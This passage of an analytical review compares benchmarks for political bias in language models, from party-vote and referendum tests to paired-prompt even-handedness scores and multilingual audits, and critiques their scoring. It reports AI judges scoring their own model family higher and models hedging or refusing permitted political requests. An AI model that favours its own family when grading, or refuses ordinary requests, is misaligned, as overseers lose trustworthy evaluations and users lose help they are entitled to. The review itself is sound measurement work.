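On gender, the other five models on average supported both a third legal gender, which the left-wing parties other than the Social Democrats want, and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, which the Christian Democrats and the nationalist Sweden Democrats want. The prompts may explain why they supported both. In Bruinsma and colleagues' example, the "neutral" version asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is a request for an essay in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The scores therefore partly reflect how readily each model goes along with a proposal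 as worded.

The closeness to the Social Democrats is weak evidence of centrism for another reason. The guides record each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that always wrote balanced text would score 0 on everything, so its distance from each party would lie between 1 and 2, depending only on how often that party's position was −2 or +2. All 48 distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92, a range that a model with no political leaning could have produced.

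Grok's difference from the other models is harder to explain as a tendency to agree with a proposal's wording. That tendency would raise its score on both gender proposals, but Grok scored lower than the other models on one and higher on the other, in the conservative direction both times. Adding a reversed version of every proposal would show how much of the remaining pattern comes from wording. The labels also need checking, because two human coders have not finished reviewing a sample of 540 texts.

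### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that run from an emotionally charged liberal one, through a neutral one, to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers on five axes:

| Axis | What lowers the grade |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
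| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one side when the user hasn't asked for one side |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

The final score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30% lower than the earlier models GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. The improvement was large in relative terms, but the earlier scores were already low. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above 0, so some of the newer models' remaining score may come from strict grading.

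OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The share of political answers that show bias would be far more informative, because most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political answers showed bias.

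In OpenAI's tests, bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. This result and Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models shift more for conservative askers could both be true, because Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far answers move from the default, while OpenAI measured how far they end up from objectivity. For example, a model that starts one step left of neutral and moves two steps towards any asker would end up three steps left of neutral with a liberal and only one step right with a conservative. OpenAI's liberal questions may also be more heated than its conservative ones. One of them asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization" while children die.

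### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to matched requests, such as one for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

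In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic ran its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result, so GPT-5's lower score may be weak evidence of how even-handed ChatGPT is.

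Anthropic continues to assess political even-handedness in new models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on it. Outsiders can run the test too, because Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues ran it on models from five companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%.

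### Two consistency scores

Phan and most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The team also built its own test, which pairs 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. The model receives 20 requests about each subject, such as to argue that it is good or to tell the user how bad it is. An AI judge then produces two scores.

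Sentiment Consistency measures whether the model uses the same rhetoric for both subjects. The judge reads both answers together, looks for 38 techniques such as selective scepticism or loaded labels, and decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether the model does what the user asked. Here the judge reads each answer alone and marks it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Both scores are averages expressed as percentages.

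A model can do well on Sentiment Consistency by answering every request with a cautious overview of both sides. Its two answers will match, but neither user gets the argument they wanted. Claude Opus 4.7 moved in this direction when Phan and colleagues added the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, and its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

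A model can do well on Helpfulness Consistency by praising or attacking whatever the user asks it to. Phan and colleagues say such a model will score badly on Sentiment Consistency because every answer manipulates the reader. That doesn't quite follow, because they instruct the judge to look for differences between the two answers. A model that flattered socialists and capitalists with equal skill should pass. In practice, models rarely manage this. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, scored 82.9% for helpfulness but 31.1% for sentiment.

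| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | – | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The name Helpfulness Consistency is misleading, because the score averages helpfulness and doesn't compare the two sides. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100%, a model that fully helps every left-wing user and refuses every right-wing user scores 50%, the same as a model that gives everyone half-hearted help.

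Some of the pairs are also poor matches. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism. Because the test combines every subject with every request, it includes a request to argue that systemic racism is good, which almost nobody on the left believes. A model that hesitates or refuses to argue this but readily praises individualism will lose points on both scores without having favoured either side.

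### Conversations that force a choice

These tests all score a single answer, but *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models through 20 role-plays, each with four stages and a closing reflection. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the model says what it thinks and feels. A privacy group then asks it to sue, the cameras flag it for a minor offence, and the police interrogate it by mistake. At each stage, the model has to weigh safety against privacy.

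Three AI judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated each answer on ten traits, five counted as left-wing and five as right-wing. The weighted total runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged between about +25 and +39. Khetan and Khetan give Grok 4.1's overall score as −7.81, −17.84 and −22.7 in different places, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Grok was to the right of the others by any of these figures, but it is unclear how far right.

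The pressure made models commit more strongly but didn't change their political leaning much. On a scale from 0 to 5, commitment rose from 3.08 for a direct political question to an average of 4.47 in the role-play. The political score moved by only 0.6 points on average between the first stage and the last. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't tell a model's own tendencies from those of the character it plays.

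The zero point is a bigger problem, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5. Khetan and Khetan conclude that AI judges don't place neutrality at the centre, but the paper's scoring weights could produce this result. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing. An answer with full marks for nuance, none for certainty and middling marks for everything else would score 8.75 + 10 = +18.75 without favouring any policy. Much of the seven models' apparent left lean may therefore come from a habit of presenting both sides.

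### How far to trust an AI judge

IssueBench provides the best evidence that an AI judge agrees with people. It checked its classifier against 500 human labels and found that it almost never mistook support for opposition. But stance is easier to recognise than even-handedness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 92% of pairs when grading even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%.

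Two graders can agree and both be wrong, especially if they were trained on similar text. The 92% agreement is also less impressive than it looks because most pairs passed, with the six models' scores averaging about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree about 82% of the time, so 92% is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The judges also apply the criteria differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a pair counts as even-handed only if a polite answer is enough even when it doesn't help the user.

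Even a perfect judge would give different results under different criteria. Suppose a chatbot writes essays for and against a carbon tax and ends both with a paragraph of counter-arguments. IssueBench would record a mild distortion of what each user asked for. Anthropic's test could still rate the pair as fully even-handed because the essays match. The Helpfulness Consistency score would probably fall because of the hedging, and under the PoliticsBench weights the added nuance would shift both essays' scores to the left.

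Developers often use a judge from the same family as the model under test, and such a judge may favour that model. Phan and colleagues' data, in which four judges scored the same six commercial models, allow a rough check. GPT-5.5 beat the six-model average by 2.7 points when it judged itself and by 0.7 points under the other three judges, a gain of about 2 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro also gained about 2 points from judging itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing.

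The effect is small, but the leading models' scores are so close that it can change which one wins. Phan and colleagues write that the ranking holds under every judge. Their own specially trained model did come first each time, but the winner among the six commercial models changed with the judge. GPT-5.5 won when it was the judge, DeepSeek won when either it or Gemini judged, and Mistral won when Claude judged.

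The judges also differed in severity. The six models averaged 55.9% with Claude as judge and 45.5% with DeepSeek. None of these studies reports rescoring old answers with a newer version of the same judge. If an update changed a judge's severity by half the gap between Claude and DeepSeek, every model would seem to have become more or less biased when only the judge had changed. Researchers can avoid this by keeping an open model such as Llama 3.1 70B as a fixed judge, though an old judge may miss subtle slant in newer models' writing.

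### Why Grok comes first and last

Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test, second of six models, but Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues repeated the test, last by a wide margin. The judge had changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had run Grok 4 with xAI's system prompt. A stricter judge can't easily explain such a large fall, because GPT-5.5 scored about the same under the new judge as GPT-5 had under the old one, and Gemini's new model scored only 6 points lower than its old one. Either Grok itself changed a great deal or the system prompt accounted for much of Grok 4's high score. Running Grok 4.3 with and without that prompt would show which explanation is right.

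Of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best consistency scores on average and Grok 4.3 had the worst, so findings about "Grok" need to specify the version. Scores also depend on how the request is worded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% on Sentiment Consistency when the user asked it to argue a point, but 18% when the user said "tell me how good" or "how bad" something is. Claude Opus 4.7's Helpfulness Consistency fell from 90% to 39% between the same two wordings. Anthropic's test consists largely of explicit tasks, such as arguments and essays, which may be why Claude does so much better on it.

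The Swedish study and PoliticsBench both place Grok to the right of its competitors. Those results are compatible with the high consistency scores of Grok 4.1 Fast, because a model can express conservative values in a role-play and still write equally good essays for both sides. Grok 4.3's low even-handedness score doesn't prove that the model helps conservatives more, because the score counts unequal pairs regardless of which side got the better answer.

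### The missing study

No one has yet scored the same answers with all of these methods, so it's impossible to say how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the prompts, criteria and judges. An affordable study could send eight current models 200 matched pairs of requests, drawn from real conversations and worded in several ways, which would produce 1,600 pairs of answers. It would then score all of them with IssueBench's stance labels, OpenAI's five axes, Anthropic's even-handedness criteria, the two consistency scores and the PoliticsBench traits. OpenAI would have to release its full grading instructions, since it has published only a simplified version.

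A human panel would read the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. Three left-wing, three centrist and three right-wing readers would rate each pair, for a total of 14,400 ratings, or about 1,200 hours at five minutes each. With 200 pairs per model, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to confirm a result like Grok 4.3's but not to distinguish 94% from 97%.

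The researchers should also include some pairs in which one essay has a known fault. They could take a left-wing and a right-wing essay of equal quality and delete the best evidence from one, choosing the left-wing essay half the time. A method that detected the deletion mainly in left-wing essays would itself be biased, since a reliable method would detect it equally often on both sides.

If left-wing and right-wing readers mostly agree about which pairs of answers are unequal, developers can use their verdicts as the standard for choosing an AI judge. If they don't, a single even-handedness score involves a hidden political choice, and developers should publish a separate score for each group of readers. In either case, the researchers should keep the answers so they can rescore them whenever a developer updates a judge and measure how much the judge has changed.

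## Votes, party positions and facts as outside yardsticks

A bias score measures distance from a neutral point that someone has to choose. Aldahoul and colleagues note that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" for this reason. Political scientists instead measure where someone stands relative to other people, without defining a neutral point.

Suppose a country is arguing over its carbon tax. A user asks a chatbot what a sensible rate would be. It suggests $50 per tonne and adds that this would cost the average household about $400 a year. Whether that answer is biased depends on the yardstick:

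| Yardstick | What it gives | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | Surveys put the preferred rate at $30 | Leans left |
| Midpoint between the parties | The left-wing party wants $90, the right-wing party $10 | Neutral |
| Legislators' votes | Parliament voted down every rate above $20 | Leans left |
| Factual record | The statistics office also estimates $400 a year | Accurate, with no verdict on the rate |

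The midpoint is also easy to move. If a green party enters parliament and demands $150, the midpoint between the outermost parties rises to $80, and the same answer now counts as leaning right.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a yardstick that doesn't need a midpoint. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, and the best answer would have the highest equal approval from both sides. An answer that 60% of each side approve beats one that 80% of the left and 40% of the right approve. An answer of just "$50" would probably do badly, even if it falls in the middle, because it gives neither side's reasons. Someone still has to decide which groups count as sides, and Stray accepts that on the most bitter topics the best available answer might satisfy only 20% of each.

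### Models beside legislators, judges and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. The models voted on 1,221 bills as if they were members of Congress, ruled on 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and answered 46 survey questions as voters. Most models fell between the two parties in Congress on the main left–right dimension. All of them were to the left of the moderate conservative justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and all were on the Democratic side when compared with voters.

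The models' opinions changed along with the three yardsticks used to judge them. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering the survey. Phi 3.5 MoE did the opposite. Changing only the comparison group should leave the models in roughly the same order, so the questions or the assigned roles must also have affected the answers.

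### The parliamentary voting benchmark

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) builds a much larger test from party votes on motions in three European parliaments. A motion proposes that parliament ask the government for something or express a view. The test covers 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024 (15 parties), 10,584 Norwegian motions from 2018 to 2024 (9 parties) and 2,480 Spanish motions from 2016 to 2025 (10 parties). Using every motion from a period avoids the hand-picking of statements that goes into questionnaires.

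Chen and colleagues gave each model only the part of the motion that demands action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. They prompted it to answer "for" or "against" or, in Spain, "abstain". A model's agreement with a party is the share of motions on which the two voted the same way. They also placed the models on a map of the parties. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties on an economic left–right scale and on a cultural scale from libertarian to traditional. Chen and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts these ratings from a party's votes, then applied it to the models' votes.

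In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones. The lean looks milder on the Dutch map, where the models scored near the middle of both 0-to-10 scales (about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one), while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2 on the cultural scale.

A habit of voting "for" could produce part of the agreement with the left. If a left-wing party supports 70% of motions and a right-wing party 40%, a model that always answers "for" agrees with them 70% and 40% of the time. The team found the same overall pattern after rewording the instruction in five ways, but none of the rewordings reversed the motion itself. The models lie almost on a straight line on the Spanish map, which may reflect this problem. Because the equation is linear, models that differed only in how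 readily they said "for" would form a straight line. Publishing the score of a hypothetical model that always votes "for" would show how much of the result needs a political explanation.

Like forced-choice questionnaires, these votes rule out balanced answers, and *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that this restriction alone may produce a left lean. In the paper's test, a model that could answer freely gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts.

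The parliamentary study also tested old and mostly small models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The results are therefore weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, but the benchmark is easy to rerun.

### Changing the party named as sponsor

Chen and colleagues then repeated the vote, adding only a statement to the prompt that the motion came from a particular party. They ran every motion with every party's name. The motion's text stayed the same, so any change in the vote came from the name.

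The Entity Bias Index is the change in a model's support for motions, in percentage points, when the prompt names a party. Suppose a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when the prompt names no party. When the prompt names party X, the model switches from "against" to "for" on 40 motions and from "for" to "against" on 140. It now supports 500 motions, so its support falls from 60% to 50% and its index for X is −10.

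Support fell most clearly when the prompt named right-wing parties, including the Dutch PVV and FvD, Norway's Progress Party, and Spain's PP and Vox. GPT-4o mini showed this strongly in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and followed no consistent political pattern. In Spain, Llama 2 7B became more supportive whichever party the prompt named, while Mistral 7B became less supportive when the prompt named nearly any Norwegian party. Some models evidently react to the mention of any party, so comparing parties with each other is safer than comparing each with the prompt that names no party.

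This is better evidence of political bias than the agreement scores, because a general tendency to vote "for" can't explain why the same motion loses more support under one party's name than another's. It isn't conclusive, because a sponsor's name provides information about what a vaguely worded motion is likely to mean in practice, and human legislators use that information too. Restricting the test to motions with precise demands, such as a stated tax rate, would largely rule out this explanation.

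### Real referendums

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models two Swiss tests. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire that candidates for parliament also fill in. The other covered 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. For each referendum, the models read the government's official summary in German and answered yes or no. Each party publishes a recommendation before a referendum, so the models can be compared with the parties on both tests.

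Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, had usable results on both the questionnaire and the referendums. They agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which way it leaned on the referendums.

Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but are cautious about concrete bills. Grok's votes fit the second part of that description, as it approved only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected 91% of those with a progressive aim and 94% of those with a conservative one. Left-wing parties support change more often, so a model that tends to reject change will seem to move right. The parliamentary motions have the opposite problem, because a model that tends to approve proposals may seem to move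 left.

Memory may explain some of the other findings. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of 48 referendums, which would make it almost perfectly neutral if measured against the electorate. But most of these outcomes were public before developers trained the models. A model that repeats them will agree most with whichever party wins most often, which in Switzerland is usually a party near the centre. Remembered outcomes could therefore cause the shift to the centre, although Barmettler argues that they couldn't because they don't determine which party a model agrees with. A check on referendums held after a model's release found no significant drop in its match with the outcomes, but the two models with reported figures had only eight such votes each.

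Researchers could avoid the problem by collecting the models' votes before polling day. At the recent rate of about ten referendums a year, collecting a sample of 48 would take nearly five years, so it would make sense to include referendums from other places, such as California.

### How predictable each party's language is

All these comparisons require the model to take a position. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) instead measures how well models predict what each party's politicians say and write.

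Their main measure, perplexity, is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. For a text t of L tokens, PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t)), where P(t) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text.

Lerner and Yvon tested five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, each before and after post-training. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 70B before post-training, on European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011.

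| Group, roughly from left to right | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Radical left | 19.7 |
| Social democrats | 17.7 |
| Greens and regionalists | 21.0 |
| Liberals | 20.6 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 17.8 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 21.6 |
| Eurosceptic right (EFD) | 17.9 |
| Members outside any group | 21.7 |

The model predicted the Eurosceptic right almost as well as the social democrats, and the Greens nearly as badly as the conservatives, so its accuracy did not rise or fall steadily from left to right.

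Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how well language models predicted their manifestos in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the best predicted family and 0 to the worst. Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 depending on the model, and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8. Conservatives came second with nine of the ten model versions and first with the tenth, always ahead of both the liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats.

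Lerner and Yvon call a model fair if it predicts all parties' speeches equally well. The unequal results matter in practice because groups whose speeches were less predictable also tended to get worse machine translations. This correlation was measured across only eight groups and ranged from −0.26 to −0.88, depending on the model and the measure of translation quality.

But low perplexity doesn't show that a model agrees with a text, since a model can predict a slogan word for word and still argue against it. The social democrats and the centre-right were the two largest groups in the European Parliament, so the training data probably contains more text like theirs. A party that uses rare names or unusual insults will also be harder to predict, whatever its policies. Post-training left the ranking of the parties by perplexity almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.97 or higher, but Aldahoul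 and colleagues found that post-training moved models' answers to policy questions clearly to the left. If both results are right, perplexity and stated positions measure different things. To isolate the effect of political content, a researcher could have the same writers put each party's case on the same topic, in the same style, and compare the perplexity of those texts.

### The argument that a good model must lean left

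The remaining yardstick is the factual record, and some people think that it favours one side. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers can't remove the left lean without making their models worse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, a harmless model avoids hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, and preventing these is a central concern of the left.
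3. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers don't train for.
4. An honest model follows the best evidence or the consensus of experts, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and calling this a bias to be removed amounts to arguing against harmlessness and honesty.

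The points about harm and missing values plausibly explain why current models lean left, but they don't show that the lean is inevitable. If developers left out loyalty and authority, they could have included them. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Many opponents of abortion consider it a grave harm to a human being, and a model trained on their idea of harmlessness would lean right on that issue. Hagendorff concedes that models take right-leaning positions on some topics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they must lean left.

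The point about honesty is stronger, since nobody wants a model to give false answers for the sake of balance. But it applies only to questions with factual answers. A model can correctly report that human activity is warming the planet without taking a position on whether a carbon tax should be $10 or $90.

### What happened when researchers trained for truth

Hagendorff cites an experiment that seems to support the point about honesty. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training so that it learns to write answers that score well. They first tested three existing reward models trained on people's preferences, and all three scored left-wing statements higher on average.

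They then trained their own models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by AI. Training three sizes of model on each dataset gave 12 combinations. They tested these on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, with one left-wing and one right-wing statement on the same topic in each pair. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

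The team tested two simple explanations for the lean. The first was that the facts themselves included political content. Such content made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after the team removed it. The second was that false statements and right-wing ones shared some habit of style, such as more use of "not". To test this, the team trained a crude model that uses only short runs of words. Style seemed a likely cause for the AI-written facts but not for the other three sets. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the team was "quite surprised" the lean persisted.

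Hagendorff suggests that the models leaned left because truthfulness means accepting the scientific consensus on matters such as climate. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well, so the models probably didn't simply learn to prefer the side with the better evidence. The coefficients that Fulay and colleagues report for the truth-trained models combine to give a left-wing advantage of 0.066 on climate change and 0.232 on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. On taxation and the death penalty, the right-wing statements scored higher.

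The test statements may also explain the left lean. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and if it wrote more fluent or more careful statements for the left, every combination would show a left lean. All 12 results rest on the same statements, so they aren't 12 separate confirmations. A simple check would be to have committed supporters of each side write the pairs.

### Which facts, and whose consensus?

Anyone who uses facts as a yardstick has to choose them, and the choice can decide the result. Immigrants in the United States are less likely to be in prison than people born there, which is awkward for many on the right. Rifles of all kinds account for a small share of American gun murders, which is awkward for many supporters of a ban on assault rifles. An accurate model would look left-wing on a test made up of facts like the first and right-wing on one made up of facts like the second.

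Neither fact settles which policy is right. A voter can accept the imprisonment figures and still want less immigration. Many test items mix facts with values, for instance by asking whether immigration is "good for the economy", which depends on whose income matters most. Wording can also add a value judgement to a factual claim. *PolBiX* (2025) reworded German claims in kinder or harsher terms while keeping the facts the same, and found that judgemental words affected whether six models rated a claim as true more than the claim's political leaning did.

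Expert consensus is a good stand-in for truth when the evidence is strong and the question is narrow. It doesn't always favour the left. For example, most economists think rent control reduces the supply of housing. But experts sometimes change their minds, and their policy advice includes value judgements. A model that defers to a public health agency on whether a vaccine works is following evidence, but if it also defers on whether schools should close, it is adopting the agency's view of how to weigh infections against lost schooling.

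A model can also reject a false claim for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested how models respond to questions that contain false claims about German parties. GPT often rejected claims about the far-right AfD even where it had shown only weak knowledge of the facts. It seems to have been reacting partly to the party's name, but a test that counted correct rejections would still count these as successes. Where its knowledge was strong, GPT rejected false claims about the far-left Die Linke nearly as often as those about the AfD (52% against 57%), so it may treat parties at both extremes differently from other parties.

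### Separating accuracy from slant

David Rozado and Philip Tetlock propose scoring a model's political preferences and its handling of evidence separately in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project page on the funding site Manifund. They have tested 30 models by changing only the political cues in otherwise matched material. When the cue was a person's politics, such as those of the author of a mathematical proof, the models slightly favoured the left, and more capable models did so less. When the evidence itself was political, such as data on whether a policy had worked, the models favoured the left more strongly, and the asymmetry was no smaller in more capable models.

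Their plan also combines the two scores into one: bias = preference × (1 − integrity), where an integrity of 1 means perfect handling of evidence. This brings back the confusion they set out to remove, because a model with perfect integrity would have a bias of zero even if it praised one party in every answer about values.

It would be better to keep the scores separate. Researchers could collect 400 factual claims, half where the truth is unwelcome to the left and half where it is unwelcome to the right. They would sort the claims by asking supporters of each side which answer they hoped was correct, before revealing the truth. Representatives of both sides would agree in advance on the record that decides each claim, and any claim without an agreed record would not be scored. Half the claims in each group would be true and half false, so that a model couldn't raise its score by agreeing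 with everything. The two groups should also be equally hard for people who support neither side.

Suppose two models are tested on 400 factual claims, 200 where the truth is unwelcome to the left and 200 where it is unwelcome to the right. Model A gets 20 wrong in each group. Model B gets 36 wrong in the first group and 4 in the second. Both are 90% accurate, but B's error rates differ by 16 percentage points, and its mistakes favour the left. With groups of this size, the margin of error on such a difference is about 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish these two models.

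Researchers would ask the value questions separately and include the relevant facts in each one, for example: "This tax would cost the average household $400 a year. Should the country adopt it?" They would compare the answers with citizens' views, the parties' midpoint and legislators' votes, and would not combine the three comparisons into one number. If a model's factual errors favoured neither side but it still leaned left on values, factual accuracy would not explain the lean.

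The same claims could also show whether training for truth pushes models left. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, using a larger balanced set as training data and test statements written by people from both sides. If the reward models no longer leaned left, the original result probably came from the choice of facts or from the test statements GPT-3.5 wrote, and running each change alone would show which. If they still leaned left, Hagendorff's claim about honesty would have much better support.

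## Audits in many languages

Most of the tests discussed so far question a model in one language, usually English. But people use chatbots in dozens of languages, and a model's political answers often change with the language of the question, as Debevc and colleagues found with the Political Compass Test. These shifts are hard to interpret because translating a question changes more than its language.

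### What a translation changes

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot in German and in French whether the country should have a carbon tax, and the German answer favors the tax more.

A model's answers may differ between languages because of how a question was translated. A German translator could call a charge on carbon emissions a *CO₂-Steuer* (a tax) or a *CO₂-Preis* (a price), and a model might respond more favorably to a price than to a tax. English offers the same choice, so this difference would be an effect of wording rather than of German.

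The training text could also explain why a model's answers differ between languages. French writing about fuel taxes often discusses the yellow vest protests of 2018, which began over a planned rise in those taxes. A model trained on this writing may be more likely to mention angry motorists when it answers in French.

Alternatively, the model may infer a different user from the language of the question. A question in German most likely comes from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and a model that adapts to its users could tailor its answer to what people there tend to believe. This would be accommodation, with language as the cue instead of a stated party affiliation.

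Most audits can't separate these explanations because they use one translation per language and don't specify where the user lives. The wording, the relevant training text and the likely user therefore all change with the language. Using several independent translations would show how much the wording matters. Varying the user's stated country while keeping the language fixed would show how much the model's assumptions about the user matter.

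### Questionnaires in 14 and 33 languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages. Larger models generally scored closer to the left-libertarian corner, especially in English, though Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian were frequent exceptions. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B scored in the authoritarian-right quadrant in Turkish. The larger Aya Expanse 32B had significantly different social scores in 53 of the 91 language pairs.

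The team worded the instruction in 11 ways, from "What is your opinion" to "How do you feel", which guards against quirks in any one wording. But it used only one version of the 62 statements per language, taken from the test's website, so a slanted translation would have pushed all 11 runs in the same direction.

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, extended the test to 50 countries and 33 languages before trying to steer the answers. They also found that models' answers varied by language, but translators had adapted the statements to each culture, so the statements weren't strictly the same.

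Their scores also depend on how confident a classifier is in the label it gives each answer. "Strongly agree" counts as 10 points at full confidence but only 5 at 50%. If the classifier is less confident in Punjabi than in English, a model will look more moderate in Punjabi even when its answers are equally strong.

### Letting each model draw its own scale

A questionnaire with fixed scoring also applies one idea of the political centre to every language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by measuring each model against its own writing. The study tested 11 models from nine developers in five countries, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large. The 16 languages included English, Arabic, Thai and Swahili, and the 14 topics included gender, immigration and public transport.

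The audit covered 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, or 2,464 combinations. For each combination, the model wrote ten texts supporting the topic's policies, ten opposing them and ten neutral ones, each from a different prompt. This produced about 74,000 texts. One prompt asked for a news article about climate change "focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies".

To place the neutral texts, the team first used software to turn every text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the cell's ten supporting texts from its ten opposing ones. For each neutral text, the classifier gives a probability p that the text belongs to the supporting side, and the score is 2p − 1. A text with p = 0.7 scores +0.4, so it reads somewhat more like the model's case for the policy than its case against. The team did this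 with three programs for turning text into numbers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. The average for a cell is its *neutral point*.

Nobody has to define the centre from outside, and swapping the labels "for" and "against" would only flip the signs. But the neutral point can't be used to tell whether a model leans left or right, or to detect a lean that moves all three kinds of text equally far in the same direction.

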